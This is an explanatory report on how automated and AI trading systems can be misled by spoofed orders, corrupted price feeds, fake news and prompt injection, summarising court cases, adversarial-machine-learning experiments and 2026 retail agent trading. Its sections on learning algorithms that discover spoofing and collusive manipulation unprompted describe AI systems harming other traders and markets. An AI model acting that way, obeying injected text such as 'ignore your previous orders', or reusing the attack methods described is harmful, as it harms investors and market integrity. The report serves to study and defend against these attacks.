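# Misleading automated trading systems to harm markets, and detecting such attacks afterwards

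## How automated traders decide, and where false information can enter

An automated trading system is software that chooses and places buy and sell orders without a person approving each one. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms have run such systems for decades. Since the spring of 2026, several American brokers have let ordinary customers do something similar by connecting an AI model to their accounts. All of these systems act on outside information: other people's orders, prices from exchanges and data vendors and, increasingly, news and social media posts. Outsiders can falsify all of these. Doing so may make one program trade badly, which mostly harms its owner, or make many programs trade badly at once, which can move a share's price for no good reason.

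Security researchers use the term adversarial input for data that someone has altered or invented to make a model commit the error the attacker wants. It is an open question how much harm such inputs can do. It is also unclear whether an investigator can show afterwards that an attack took place, since a program that sold on a false report and one that guessed wrong leave rather similar trading records. The answers to both questions depend on how the software gets from data to a trade.

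### From data to order

Suppose a program holds 1,000 shares of a manufacturer, at about $50 each. It collects market data: recent prices, the number of shares changing hands, and indicators computed from these, such as the average price over the past ten days. It may also collect text, such as headlines and company announcements. From these inputs, a model predicts that the share price will fall 2% by tomorrow. A sizing rule then determines how many shares to trade. The rule might be to sell half the holding when the predicted fall exceeds 1%, and all of it when the fall exceeds 3%. The program therefore writes an order to sell 500 shares, which the broker checks against limits on size and funds before it goes to the exchange.

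A false input can change the trade even if it changes the forecast only slightly. Under this rule, shifting the forecast from a 0.9% fall to a 1.1% fall makes the system sell 500 shares instead of making no trade.

Automated trading systems differ mainly in how they turn data into decisions. In a fixed-rule system, a person writes the whole formula, such as buying when the ten-day average price rises above the fifty-day average. With a machine-learning predictor, the programmer chooses the inputs and the quantity to forecast, and the software works out the relation between them from past data. Often nobody can state that relation. An AI trading agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to choose trades based on news and market data together.

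Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write such an agent as a function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here m is a snapshot of the market, x is the text, and the action is to buy, sell or hold. The last two outputs are prices at which the position closes automatically, to take a profit or limit a loss. Wang and Saxena's test agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap OpenAI model. More elaborate designs divide the work among several model calls, which are assigned the roles of analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Wang and Saxena argue that these designs can take minutes per decision, by which time news has lost its trading value.

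This function no longer has a separate sizing rule. The model picks both the direction and the quantity, so a false headline can control both. A fixed limit in ordinary code would contain the damage, but published designs tend to lack one. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) report a companion review of 15 academic designs. None of the seven with released code enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. These are research designs, and a broker can impose its own limits on any agent a customer connects.

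### What an order does to the price

An exchange keeps an order book, its list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Suppose the best offers to buy the manufacturer's shares are 300 shares at $49.99, 400 at $49.98 and 500 at $49.97. A trader who sells 1,000 shares immediately gets $49.99 each for the first 300, $49.98 for the next 400 and $49.97 for the last 300, an average of $49.98. The best remaining offer to buy is $49.97, so the sale has pushed the price down by two cents simply by using up the higher offers.

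Many of those waiting orders belong to market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell all day and live off the small gap between the two prices. A market maker loses money whenever the person on the other side knows something it does not. It cannot tell who that is, so it treats a run of selling as a hint of bad news and lowers its prices. The economist Albert Kyle worked out the logic in a 1985 model, and it yields the simplest formula for price impact, meaning how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price:

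price change = λ × net order flow

Net order flow is the number of shares that impatient buyers take minus the number that impatient sellers unload, and λ (lambda) is how much the price moves per share of net order flow. If buyers take 30,000 shares over ten minutes and sellers unload 70,000, net order flow is −40,000. With λ at one cent per 1,000 shares, the formula gives a fall of 40 cents, from $50.00 to $49.60. For a small company whose shares few people trade, λ might be ten times as large, and the same net order flow would lower the price by $4.00.

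The formula is a first approximation. Very large orders usually move prices less than in proportion to their size, and λ jumps when frightened market makers withdraw their orders. The formula has no term for why people sold, so selling on a false report moves the price as far as selling on a true one, at least until the truth becomes known. The price change also depends on everyone's combined sales. In the example, one agent selling 100 shares moves the price by a tenth of a cent, but 400 agents doing so together cause the whole 40-cent fall.

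An attacker can profit from a falling price by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. Shorting 5,000 shares at $50.00 and buying them back at $49.60 earns $2,000, minus the borrowing fee and any loss from the attacker's own trades moving the price. If a false report raises the price, the attacker buys first and sells afterwards.

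### The ways in

Orders are the first place where false information can enter. Many systems use the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book to predict the next price move, and anyone with a trading account can add orders. Spoofers exploit this by creating a false picture of supply or demand with orders they intend to cancel.

Price data can also go wrong between the exchange and the model. A price may pass through a data vendor, a network and a database before the software uses it, and a change at any of these points gives the model a false price. This route is usually harder for an attacker than the others because it requires breaking into a system or controlling one of the sources.

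Text is the easiest input for an attacker to falsify. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena assume a very weak attacker, who can only post on public channels such as X or Reddit and knows neither the trading agent's model nor its instructions. Yet none of the 15 academic designs in their review both checks where a news item came from and looks for a second outlet that confirms it.

False information that enters by one of these routes can reach a trader through another. Robinhood, a large American retail broker, plans to offer its customers' agents a data service, at $8 a month, that tracks social media posts about thousands of stocks. A batch of false posts could reach an agent through such a service as a signal with no visible trace of the posts behind it. Likewise, false orders can make a share's price plunge, and an accurate headline about the fall can then lead an agent that reads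 only news to trade on the effects of those orders.

### Misled, hacked or broken

A misled system does what its owner built it to do, but with false data. Wang and Saxena point out that the agent is already instructed to treat news as evidence and act on it, so the attacker does not have to defeat its instructions. In a hacked system, by contrast, the attacker has changed the system's code, instructions, stored memory, or the passwords that let it trade. A system can also malfunction without an attacker. In 2012, a botched software update at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

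The same episode can involve both hacking and deception. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The report misled trading programs into selling, although the programs themselves had not been hacked.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. It is text that gives the model instructions, such as the classic "ignore your previous orders", instead of making a false claim about the world. It can arrive through the same feed as a fake headline, but it works by replacing the owner's instructions, so *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* classes it with direct attacks on the agent. A workable test is to count the system as misled only if the owner's instructions still govern the trade.

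Whether a system was misled, hacked or malfunctioning determines which safeguards apply and what evidence to look for. European rules require trading firms to check orders before they go out, and Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes the purpose of these checks as preventing erroneous orders and malfunctions that could trigger disorderly markets. Such checks would suit a malfunction like Knight Capital's. They are less useful against a fake headline, because the resulting order may be of a normal size, in a normal share, and from a system that is working correctly. A hack tends to leave odd logins or altered files, and a malfunction leaves a bug that an engineer can find. When a system is misled, the only fault is in what the model read, so if nobody kept a copy, investigators may have nothing to examine.

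### Who uses them in 2026

It is hard to say how much of the market each kind of system accounts for, and the firm figures are old. According to CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note on a study by the European Union's markets regulator, high-frequency trading, the fastest sort of automated trading, made up between 24% and 43%, depending on the method of counting, of the value of shares traded in a sample of 100 European stocks in May 2013. The same regulator, ESMA (2026), now refers to the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading" but gives no figure for it.

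The evidence suggests that professional firms use language models to support their work but not yet to trade. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed practice in *AI in Trading* (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *AI in Markets* that the board found AI more embedded in firms' processes but not yet operating autonomously in market-facing roles. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, drew on the same review in the speech *Agents of change*, saying that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and "that could change quickly". The automated systems that move most professional money are therefore probably still fixed rules and machine-learning predictors, for which false orders and false prices matter more than false text.

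Retail brokers, by contrast, have begun letting customers trade through AI agents. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, agent trading started at the broker Public on March 31, 2026, at Robinhood on May 27 and at the crypto exchange Coinbase on June 11. The Information reported that Robinhood's customers, who numbered 27.7 million, had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. By September 29, more than 150,000 customers had such accounts, or about half of one percent of its customers, according to Robinhood (2026).

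At first these customers had to connect an agent of their own. In September Robinhood announced an agent inside its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described it as open that week to all of the company's roughly 29 million customers, but Robinhood had promised it "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. Roberts also wrote that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood had counted uses of its tools, which need not involve a trade. Spread over 150,000 customers, that is about 200 uses each per day, most of which are very unlikely to be orders.

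Some agent accounts do not hold an automated trading system in the strict sense. The in-app agent asks the customer to approve each trade unless the customer switches that setting off, and it can use only the money in its own separate account. Approval can help protect against a false headline, but only if the customer checks it more thoroughly than the agent did.

On June 23, 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026), two House Democrats, sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, a letter with 13 questions that several colleagues also signed. They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents trained on similar data would herd (all trade the same way), whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, prompt injection or social media rumors, and whether it required safeguards such as position limits and transaction logs.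 The letter described the output of these models as hard to reproduce and audit, which, if true, would make attacks harder to investigate. The lawmakers requested answers by July 31. The blog elmerdata.ai (2026) reported in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* that it could find no public reply by August 13.

### Degrees of harm, and who would want it

The smallest harm is a loss to one trader, whose program sells an asset for $49.60 when it could have sold it for $50.00. The market as a whole keeps functioning.

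In a brief price distortion, enough trading follows the false input to push the price away from where it would otherwise have been, and the price comes back within minutes or hours. A flash crash is an extreme example. The one in May 2010 briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value, though it did not start with a fake headline. Those who sell at the bottom do not get their money back when the price recovers.

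Lasting damage to the financial system means that banks or funds fail, companies cannot raise money, or investors stay away long after the false information has been corrected. A price that falls and recovers within hours does none of this by itself. The fall would have to cause something irreversible, such as the default of a fund that had borrowed heavily against its shares. Regulators take the possibility seriously. *AI in Capital Markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists poisoned data as a systemic risk, and Breeden warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. Neither warning is based on a case in which this happened.

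An attacker may want profit or disruption, and the two call for different attacks. A brief distortion is enough for profit, and a small one that nobody investigates is better than a crash. But the attacker must hold a position before the price moves, which takes money and a brokerage account. The weak attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* has neither, so a social media account alone would not let them profit from short selling, which the paper gives as an example of how a false story can make money. An attacker who wants disruption, such as a hostile state or a political group, gains from the damage itself or the fear it causes, so they need not place a trade that an investigator could find.

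## Misleading traders with deceptive orders and trades

When an order arrives, the exchange adds it to the order book and sends the updated book to everyone who pays for the feed, so the order becomes part of the data that other people's software reads. The feed shows prices and quantities, but usually not who placed an order and never why. An order from a fund that wants to buy 900 shares therefore looks the same as one from a trader who only wants others to think there is demand.

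Many automated trading systems boil the book down to one number, the order imbalance:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the number of shares that buyers bid for and A is the number that sellers offer, often counted only at the best price on each side. The value of I lies between −1 (only sellers) and 1 (only buyers). If buyers bid for 300 shares and sellers offer 300, I is 0. If a trader then adds bids for 900 shares they do not want, B rises to 1,200 and I rises to 900/1,500, or 0.6.

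In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to measure how trading varies with this number. They call the book buy-heavy when I is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. In Apple's shares, orders for immediate purchase arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy, three times as often as when it was balanced. These orders averaged 62 shares, compared with 111 when the book was balanced, but still added up to about 33 shares a second, compared with 20. The 900 deceptive bids would therefore put the book in the state in which traders buy fastest. Most of the imbalances in this data were presumably genuine, so the figures do not prove that a false one draws the same response, although software that looks only at I cannot distinguish a false imbalance from a genuine one.

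### Spoofing, layering and momentum ignition

A spoofer who wants to sell places a genuine sell order, along with large bids that they intend to cancel. Other traders take the bids as a sign that the price will rise, so they buy, some from the spoofer. The spoofer thus sells sooner or at a better price than they otherwise could, then cancels the bids. A spoofer who wants to buy does the reverse. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) lists layering among the spoofer's tactics. In layering, the spoofer places deceptive orders at several prices, so that the whole order book looks lopsided.

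Momentum ignition relies on real trades. The manipulator buys fast enough to start a rise, hopes that trend-following programs will join in, and sells to them at the higher price. This ties up more money than spoofing, and the manipulator is left holding the shares if nobody follows. A manipulator can also use real trades to move a price and profit from a larger bet elsewhere. India's markets regulator alleged in 2025 that the American firm Jane Street had done this with index options, but the firm denied wrongdoing.

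American law defines spoofing but not momentum ignition. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. That provision covers futures and other commodity markets, while for shares the authorities rely on older, general bans on manipulation. The definition has to depend on intent because traders routinely cancel orders. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) report in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* that Apple's order book, when balanced, received about seven new buy orders and six cancellations a second. They consider the definition too narrow because a trader can let a deceptive order expire instead of cancelling it.

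### Timber Hill and Coscia

In late 2007, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other found the same flaw in the software of Timber Hill, a market maker owned by the American group Interactive Brokers. The software quoted prices all day in thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes how the program raised its quotes whenever somebody bought from it, however few shares. Each trader would buy a large block, make several small purchases to push the quotes up, and sell the block back at the higher price, usually within a few minutes. They also did the reverse, selling first.

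Under the simple price-impact formula, buying 10 shares should move a price a thousandth as far as buying 10,000. Timber Hill's program did not account for trade size, so moving its price was very cheap. Prosecutors counted 42 instances by one trader and 30 by the other, with gross gains of 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or roughly $75,000 together at the time. On March 14, 2008, the exchange halted trading in one of the shares because it had become so volatile.

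The Oslo district court convicted both men in 2010 and gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. In May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal, by three votes to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

The leading opinion nevertheless agreed with the prosecution on several points. It found that the small purchases were meant to move the price and that this fell within the wording of the ban on misleading signals, even though every trade was real and the traders sometimes lost money. Expert witnesses had argued that a rational trader would see through the pattern, but the opinion found that this would take a trained eye. The deciding point was that some conduct that fits the wording of the ban is still lawful under Norwegian and EU law, and Norges Høyesterett placed these trades in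 that category. Finextra reported that the court considered the men to have acted in full transparency. The judgment does not make tricking algorithms lawful in general.

By contrast, the deceptive orders of Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, hardly ever led to a trade. In 2011 he had a programmer write software that placed a small genuine order on one side of the order book and large deceptive orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones. According to the federal appeals court in Chicago in *United States v. Coscia*, a full cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and the software repeated it tens of thousands of times, earning him $1.4 million in about ten weeks. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

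Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open, but the programmer testified that Coscia had wanted them to work as decoys. In 2015 a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in the first criminal trial under the Dodd-Frank provision, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Prosecutors also used the provision against Navinder Sarao, a British trader who was spoofing on the day of the 2010 flash crash. Britain's regulator brought its own case against Coscia. *Legal and Economic Implications from Recent UK Spoofing Cases* (2022) compares that case with the regulator's action against the trading firm Da Vinci. The two strategies differed in some respects, but the regulators appear to have relied on features that the cases shared.

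### Attacks on models that read the order book

Coscia's software followed a strategy that a person had designed. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, asked whether a computer could work out the most misleading orders by itself. They trained a linear model, a plain neural network and an LSTM (a type of network designed for sequences) on Nasdaq data from the autumn of 2019. Each model read a minute of order-book data, condensed into an average of the ten best prices on each side weighted by the number of shares at each, and predicted whether that average would be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

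The first attack had full access to the model and could use the whole minute of data in advance. It added orders to the recorded book and adjusted them step by step to increase the model's error, until the prediction changed or the orders would have cost more than $100,000 to fill. For comparison, the researchers also added random orders worth more than $2 million.

The researchers admit that the first attack is unrealistic, since no attacker can see the future. For the second, they computed one fixed pattern of orders from older data and applied it unchanged to new data. They also tested a pattern prepared on one model against the others, as an attacker who could not see a rival's software would have to do. The last column of the table gives the success rate of a pattern prepared on the plain neural network, measured as the share of otherwise correct predictions that it changed to the intended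 wrong one.

| Model (Ford shares) | Accuracy, untouched data | Accuracy, random orders | Accuracy, first attack | Average capital, first attack | Success rate, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 11.9% |
| Plain neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | $10,340 | 40.5% |

The fixed pattern added only 0.8% to the shares in the book. It worked even better on the LSTM than on the model the computer had prepared it for, although the LSTM had resisted the first attack best. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that the first attack had failed to find the LSTM's weaknesses. Nvidia was much harder to attack than Ford. Its shares cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and it had a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Because orders come in whole shares, this gave the computer less room for fine adjustments.

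Some of the calculated orders clustered at the edges of the order book, much as a human spoofer's do. The linear model, the simplest of the three, was the least affected by the fixed pattern. But the experiment replayed a recording, so no other trader could respond to the added orders, and the models never placed a trade. The models were also barely better than guesswork, and a commercial model might be harder or easier to mislead.

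*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulated a whole market so that participants could react to the attacker's orders. The market had 40 investors and one market maker, which raised its quotes when the order book contained more bids than offers and lowered them in the opposite case. The attacker could not see this rule, so it trained its own model to predict the next price move from the order book. It then placed small orders calculated to make that model fail, which were meant to mislead the market maker too. In a control version, an otherwise identical trader placed its orders at random.

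Over 5,000 simulations of each setup, the market maker's median profit was 54,000 without an intruder. It fell to 95% of that with the random trader and to 92% with the attacker. The average profit fell to 71% and 67% respectively. Most of the damage thus came from the extra orders in the book, and the attacker's choice of orders added only three or four percentage points. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, and the ordinary investors ended up better off. Miot concludes that a profitable attack would take more work.

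### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

In both experiments, a researcher told the computer to mislead. Later work has examined whether a trading algorithm would mislead if told only to make money.

Cartea and colleagues model a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm. At each step the algorithm can place a small or a large order on either side of the book, trade immediately or do nothing. Its reward is

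trading gain − α × q²

where q is the number of units it holds and α (alpha) is how much the firm dislikes holding them. No action on the list is called spoofing. Yet if the algorithm holds shares that it wants to sell, it can place a large bid, wait for the book to become buy-heavy, and then offer its shares to the buyers who arrive.

They prove that spoofing becomes the best strategy for some range of α if a sell order is more likely to trade than a buy order in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. For Apple, over five seconds, a sell order had a 58% chance of trading and a buy order 47% in a buy-heavy book, compared with 44% and 62% in a sell-heavy one. Every Nasdaq share that they tested met both conditions. When α is very high, the algorithm does not spoof, because the risk that somebody accepts the large bid is too great. The result applies to a model, and nobody has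 caught a real firm's algorithm arriving at this strategy. In the basic version of the model, a large order always makes its side of the book the heavier one, but the proof still holds if this happens only most of the time.

A different way to profit comes from how prices respond to the size of a trade. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which a trade of v shares shifts the price by

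θ × |v|^δ, upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale

with θ (theta) a constant and δ (delta) set at 0.1. A trade ten times as large then moves the price only 1.26 times as far. Ten small purchases therefore push the price up much further than one large sale of the same total pushes it down, and a trader can end with no shares and a profit. With δ equal to 1, as in Kyle's formula, the pushes cancel out and, at the trading costs in their simulation, only a loss remains. Timber Hill's program, whose response did not depend on size, behaved roughly as if δ were zero.

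The learning algorithm found profitable manipulation without being given the formula. At moderate volatility, it did better than a conventional method that was given the formula but had to estimate its constants from the same amount of data. When random price swings were large, neither method could find the opportunity. Real markets respond less than proportionally to large trades, though 0.1 is an extreme value.

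Several algorithms may also manipulate a price together. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market where this happens in the working paper behind Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the simulated market, which contains a few well-informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every pricing error. The speculators are learning algorithms that can plan several steps ahead. When good news arrives, they buy together until the price exceeds what the news justifies, then sell to the trend-followers on the way down. This is momentum ignition by a group, and it also works with falling prices.

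Such a scheme should be hard to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator gains by selling before the others, and if the bubble never forms, the others have little means of punishing a defector. Without communicating, the algorithms overcame this by using price levels as triggers. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that, in the group's related work on collusion, a deviation pushes the price past a threshold and triggers aggressive trading by the others, which makes deviating unprofitable. He says the mechanism behind manipulation is similar but more complex.

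Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers in a laboratory, do not know that they are in an experiment. This is a fair point about the algorithms, but it does not cover the trend-followers and arbitrageurs, whose behavior the researchers wrote themselves. This matters because the destabilizing strategies appear when trend-following is strong. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) comes closest to a test on real data. Its pilot in cryptocurrency markets linked trading that resembled a trained manipulator's to rare but persistent episodes of market stress, though this resemblance does not establish that anybody manipulated those markets.

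### Whether deceptive orders pay

A deceptive order is a binding offer while it stands, so another trader may accept it and leave the spoofer with unwanted shares. In a fast market, the order book may also change within milliseconds and make the deception useless.

The first risk depends largely on how long the order stands. Cartea and colleagues estimate that a small bid at the best price in a balanced Apple book has a 52% chance of trading within five seconds but only 7% within half a second. However, cancelling the bid sooner also reduces its benefit. A genuine sell order has a 9.3% chance of trading within half a second when the book is buy-heavy, against 5.8% when it is balanced. On these figures, the deceptive bid is twice as likely to trade within half a second as to cause an extra sale.

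A spoofer can reduce this risk by bidding below the best price, and *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* cites earlier evidence that spoofers place their orders deep in the book. Those bids don't affect a system that counts only the shares at the best prices, but they would influence a model like Goldblum and colleagues', which uses ten price levels. An unwanted trade is also not always a loss. In Cartea and colleagues' model, a market maker with a low α may prefer that somebody accepts the deceptive bid, because it can then resell at the higher offer price for a profit.

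In the two early experiments, Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of an attack at less than a dollar, while Miot's attacker lost heavily. The first figure comes from recorded market data, in which prices go up about as often as down after the attacker's orders trade. Miot's attacker kept trading in a market that responded to it, so its loss is the better warning for anyone hoping to profit. An attacker who wants only to disrupt the market could accept such a loss.

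A stale attack is weaker but can still work. The fixed patterns in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment could not adapt to events, yet they changed 10% to 40% of the predictions they targeted. A misleading order also has a longer effect on models that use a full minute of data than on a system that uses only the latest order book. The Norwegian traders avoided the problem by choosing shares that few other people traded, so nobody disturbed the pattern for a few minutes. Coscia traded in busy futures markets and made up for small gains by repeating his scheme many times.

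An AI trading agent that takes seconds or minutes to make each decision would usually miss such orders and see only the price after they had moved it.

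## Misleading traders with corrupted price data

Someone who controls or breaks into a price feed can mislead a trading program without placing any orders. Unlike a spoofer, the attacker therefore does not risk ending up with unwanted shares. Other traders still see the true price, so they do not react.

An altered price feed can change a program's decisions but not the price at which its orders trade. If a share trades at $50.00 and the feed shows $49.00, a program that buys the apparent bargain still pays $50.00. It loses money by trading at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and the gain goes to whoever happens to be on the other side of the trade.

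### A few cents, computed in advance

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) laid the groundwork for research on this attack in *Taking Over the Stock Market*. They considered three attackers: a hacker who intercepts price data on its way to one trader, a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has broken into an honest broker's systems. An attacker who controls a broker's data can mislead every customer who relies on it, rather than a single trader's program.

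An attacker would face two difficulties. Prices change so fast that a change calculated for one moment is out of date by the next. The attacker also does not know what the program would have predicted without interference, and a change that turns one forecast from "fall" to "rise" might do the opposite to another. Nehemya and colleagues therefore used a computer to find one fixed pattern of small changes that would work on nearly all of a set of old data with equal numbers of rises and falls. The attacker prepares this pattern in advance and adds it to whatever prices arrive. Goldblum and colleagues used the same idea for a fixed pattern of orders, but other traders can change an order book before the added orders have any effect.

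The measure of success is the targeted fooling rate:

targeted fooling rate = share of samples x for which f(x + v) = y

Here f is the prediction model, x is a stretch of price data, v is the fixed alteration and y is the prediction the attacker wants. In the experiment, y was always "the price will rise". A cap on the size of v kept the altered prices looking like normal fluctuations.

The researchers used minute-by-minute share prices and trading volumes of large American companies from September 2017 to February 2018. They trained three neural networks to predict from 25 minutes of data whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. These were a plain deep network, a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in a sequence, and a recurrent network, which processes the sequence in order. Their predictions on new data were correct 66% to 68% of the time, compared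 with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers computed the alteration from 120 samples taken on three days in early January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks.

An alteration of about 0.02% of the share price produced an average targeted fooling rate above 92% for five well-known shares. Random noise of the same size changed the rate by no more than about 2%. A further test covered 15 shares in three price groups:

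| Average share price | Average alteration | Targeted fooling rate | Misclassified, alteration | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 26.6 cents | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| $545 | 15.2 cents | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $141 | 3.6 cents | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The targeted fooling rate somewhat overstates the attack's strength. Half the samples were real rises, so the models would have predicted a rise in roughly half the cases anyway. The last two columns appear to count predictions that differ from the model's predictions on clean data, which would mean that the alteration changed about two in five. That is still enough to ruin a model, because one that predicts a rise 92% of the time when only half the prices rise can be right at most 58% of the time.

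Random noise also changed about one prediction in six, but in both directions, so the share of predicted rises stayed nearly the same. Models this sensitive would react to ordinary data errors too, which makes an attack somewhat harder to distinguish from such an error.

A few cents can matter because the models worked with changes in the price rather than the price itself. The software split each 25 minutes into five blocks and calculated the trend and variability within each block and the change in average price from one block to the next. If a share stays at $141.00 throughout, lowering the early prices by three cents and raising the late ones by three cents creates a slight upward trend.

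The alteration generally became less effective as the weeks passed. It had been prepared on calm days to make the models predict a rise, and it worked least well from February 2 to 8, when the market fell sharply several times. An attacker hoping to start a crash would want the models to predict a fall, but the experiment did not test this.

Nehemya and colleagues also applied the alteration prepared for each network to the other two. For IBM and Apple shares, the targeted fooling rate was between 93% and 95% in every pairing. The three networks used the same training data and the same code to condense it, and the researchers think the shared code explains the result. Competing firms would not share their data or code. Amateurs, however, often copy each other's code. Wang and Saxena note that the most widely used academic design for AI trading agents has more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks,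 on the code-sharing site GitHub. But that design relies on a language model, so this alteration might not affect it.

### Detection and retraining

Nehemya and colleagues tested defences by giving the defender a large and unrealistic advantage, knowledge of the exact alteration in advance. They trained two detectors on data in which 10% of the samples contained the alteration. One compared each new sample with the most similar training samples and failed to find the altered data. The other, a neural network, found more of it but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both got worse over time. The researchers suspect that detecting the alteration requires knowing what the normal price would have been, which is about as hard as predicting the market.

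They also retrained a trading model on altered samples labelled with the correct answers. When these made up 40% of the retraining data, the targeted fooling rate fell from over 90% to around 70%. But accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over a coin toss. Its owner would have to accept this lower accuracy every day in return for partial protection against an attack that might never come.

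*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate project at the University of Toronto, attacked a newer model that reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. An attacker with full access to the model could double the upward slope of the average forecast by changing prices by up to 2%. The forecasts' average error rose only from 2.15 to 2.26, so an owner who monitored accuracy would probably not notice. Detectors trained to spot the altered data were right 52% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the changes were up to 100 times as large as those of Nehemya and colleagues, and anyone can check daily prices against another source.

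That suggests traders could defend themselves more simply by buying data from several brokers and discarding prices that disagree. Regulators could make the same comparison after an incident. But extra feeds cost money, and small timing differences produce mismatches even when nobody has interfered. Nehemya and colleagues expect that some traders would rather risk an attack than slow their systems down.

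### One share on one day

All these tests measured predictions, and a wrong prediction does not always cost money. The attackers could also alter the data for as long as they liked, and in most tests they knew the model. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) consider such conditions hard to meet because trading systems are highly secure.

The same three researchers, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025), had already tested a much weaker attacker in *The Ephemeral Threat*. Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026) describe this attacker's limits in *SAMLAF*, their report on the project. The attacker can intercept data on its way from the broker, but may alter the price of only one share on one day, by an amount small enough to pass for a transmission error. The attacker cannot see inside the system, so it cannot work out which day to choose or how large the alteration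 should be.

The researchers attacked a complete trading system. It used an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Goldblum and colleagues also attacked, to predict the next day's prices of 38 shares, and traded on the predictions. Without interference, it made a 25% profit in a two-year simulation on real data. The researchers then tried alterations on each of the simulation's 666 days, one day at a time. More than 60% of the alterations lowered the system's final return.

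In an example that Apruzzese and Rizvani describe, the alteration had almost no effect on the forecasts but changed one trade. The system then had different amounts of cash and shares, which affected every later decision, and it ended with a smaller profit than it would otherwise have made. Its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because the system still made money.

Under these conditions the attack can still do harm, but the attacker can't control its effect. Up to 40% of the alterations did not lower the return, and some may have raised it. If a small disturbance to a long chain of trades were as likely to help as to hurt, about half would lower the return, and 60% is not far above that. An attacker who only wants to cause damage might accept those odds, but one who needs a particular share to move on a particular day could not rely on them.

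Much cruder alterations can mislead AI trading agents. These agents usually get prices through tools, separate programs that fetch data on request. In a simulation for *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced such a tool with a compromised one. One day it reported that Microsoft had fallen 61%, to $200, and Apple 60%, to $100. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tool reported prices of $520.54 and $258.45, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent made no trades because it wrongly treated nine Apple shares as still in the account.

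With a real broker, the agent would have paid the true price for shares that only looked cheap in the corrupted data, and it would have made nothing when the false price rebounded. A check against any independent source would have shown that the 60% fall in Apple's price was false. But the compromised tool could falsify news and social media data as well as prices, so an agent that compared them would have found them consistent.

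### Price oracles and Mango Markets

An attacker can also mislead a model by trading to move the real price. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from inventing data. Moving a real price requires no break-in, and comparing feeds does not reveal the manipulation because they all show the same price. The largest example in this section used this method, although its victim was an automated lending program, not a trader.

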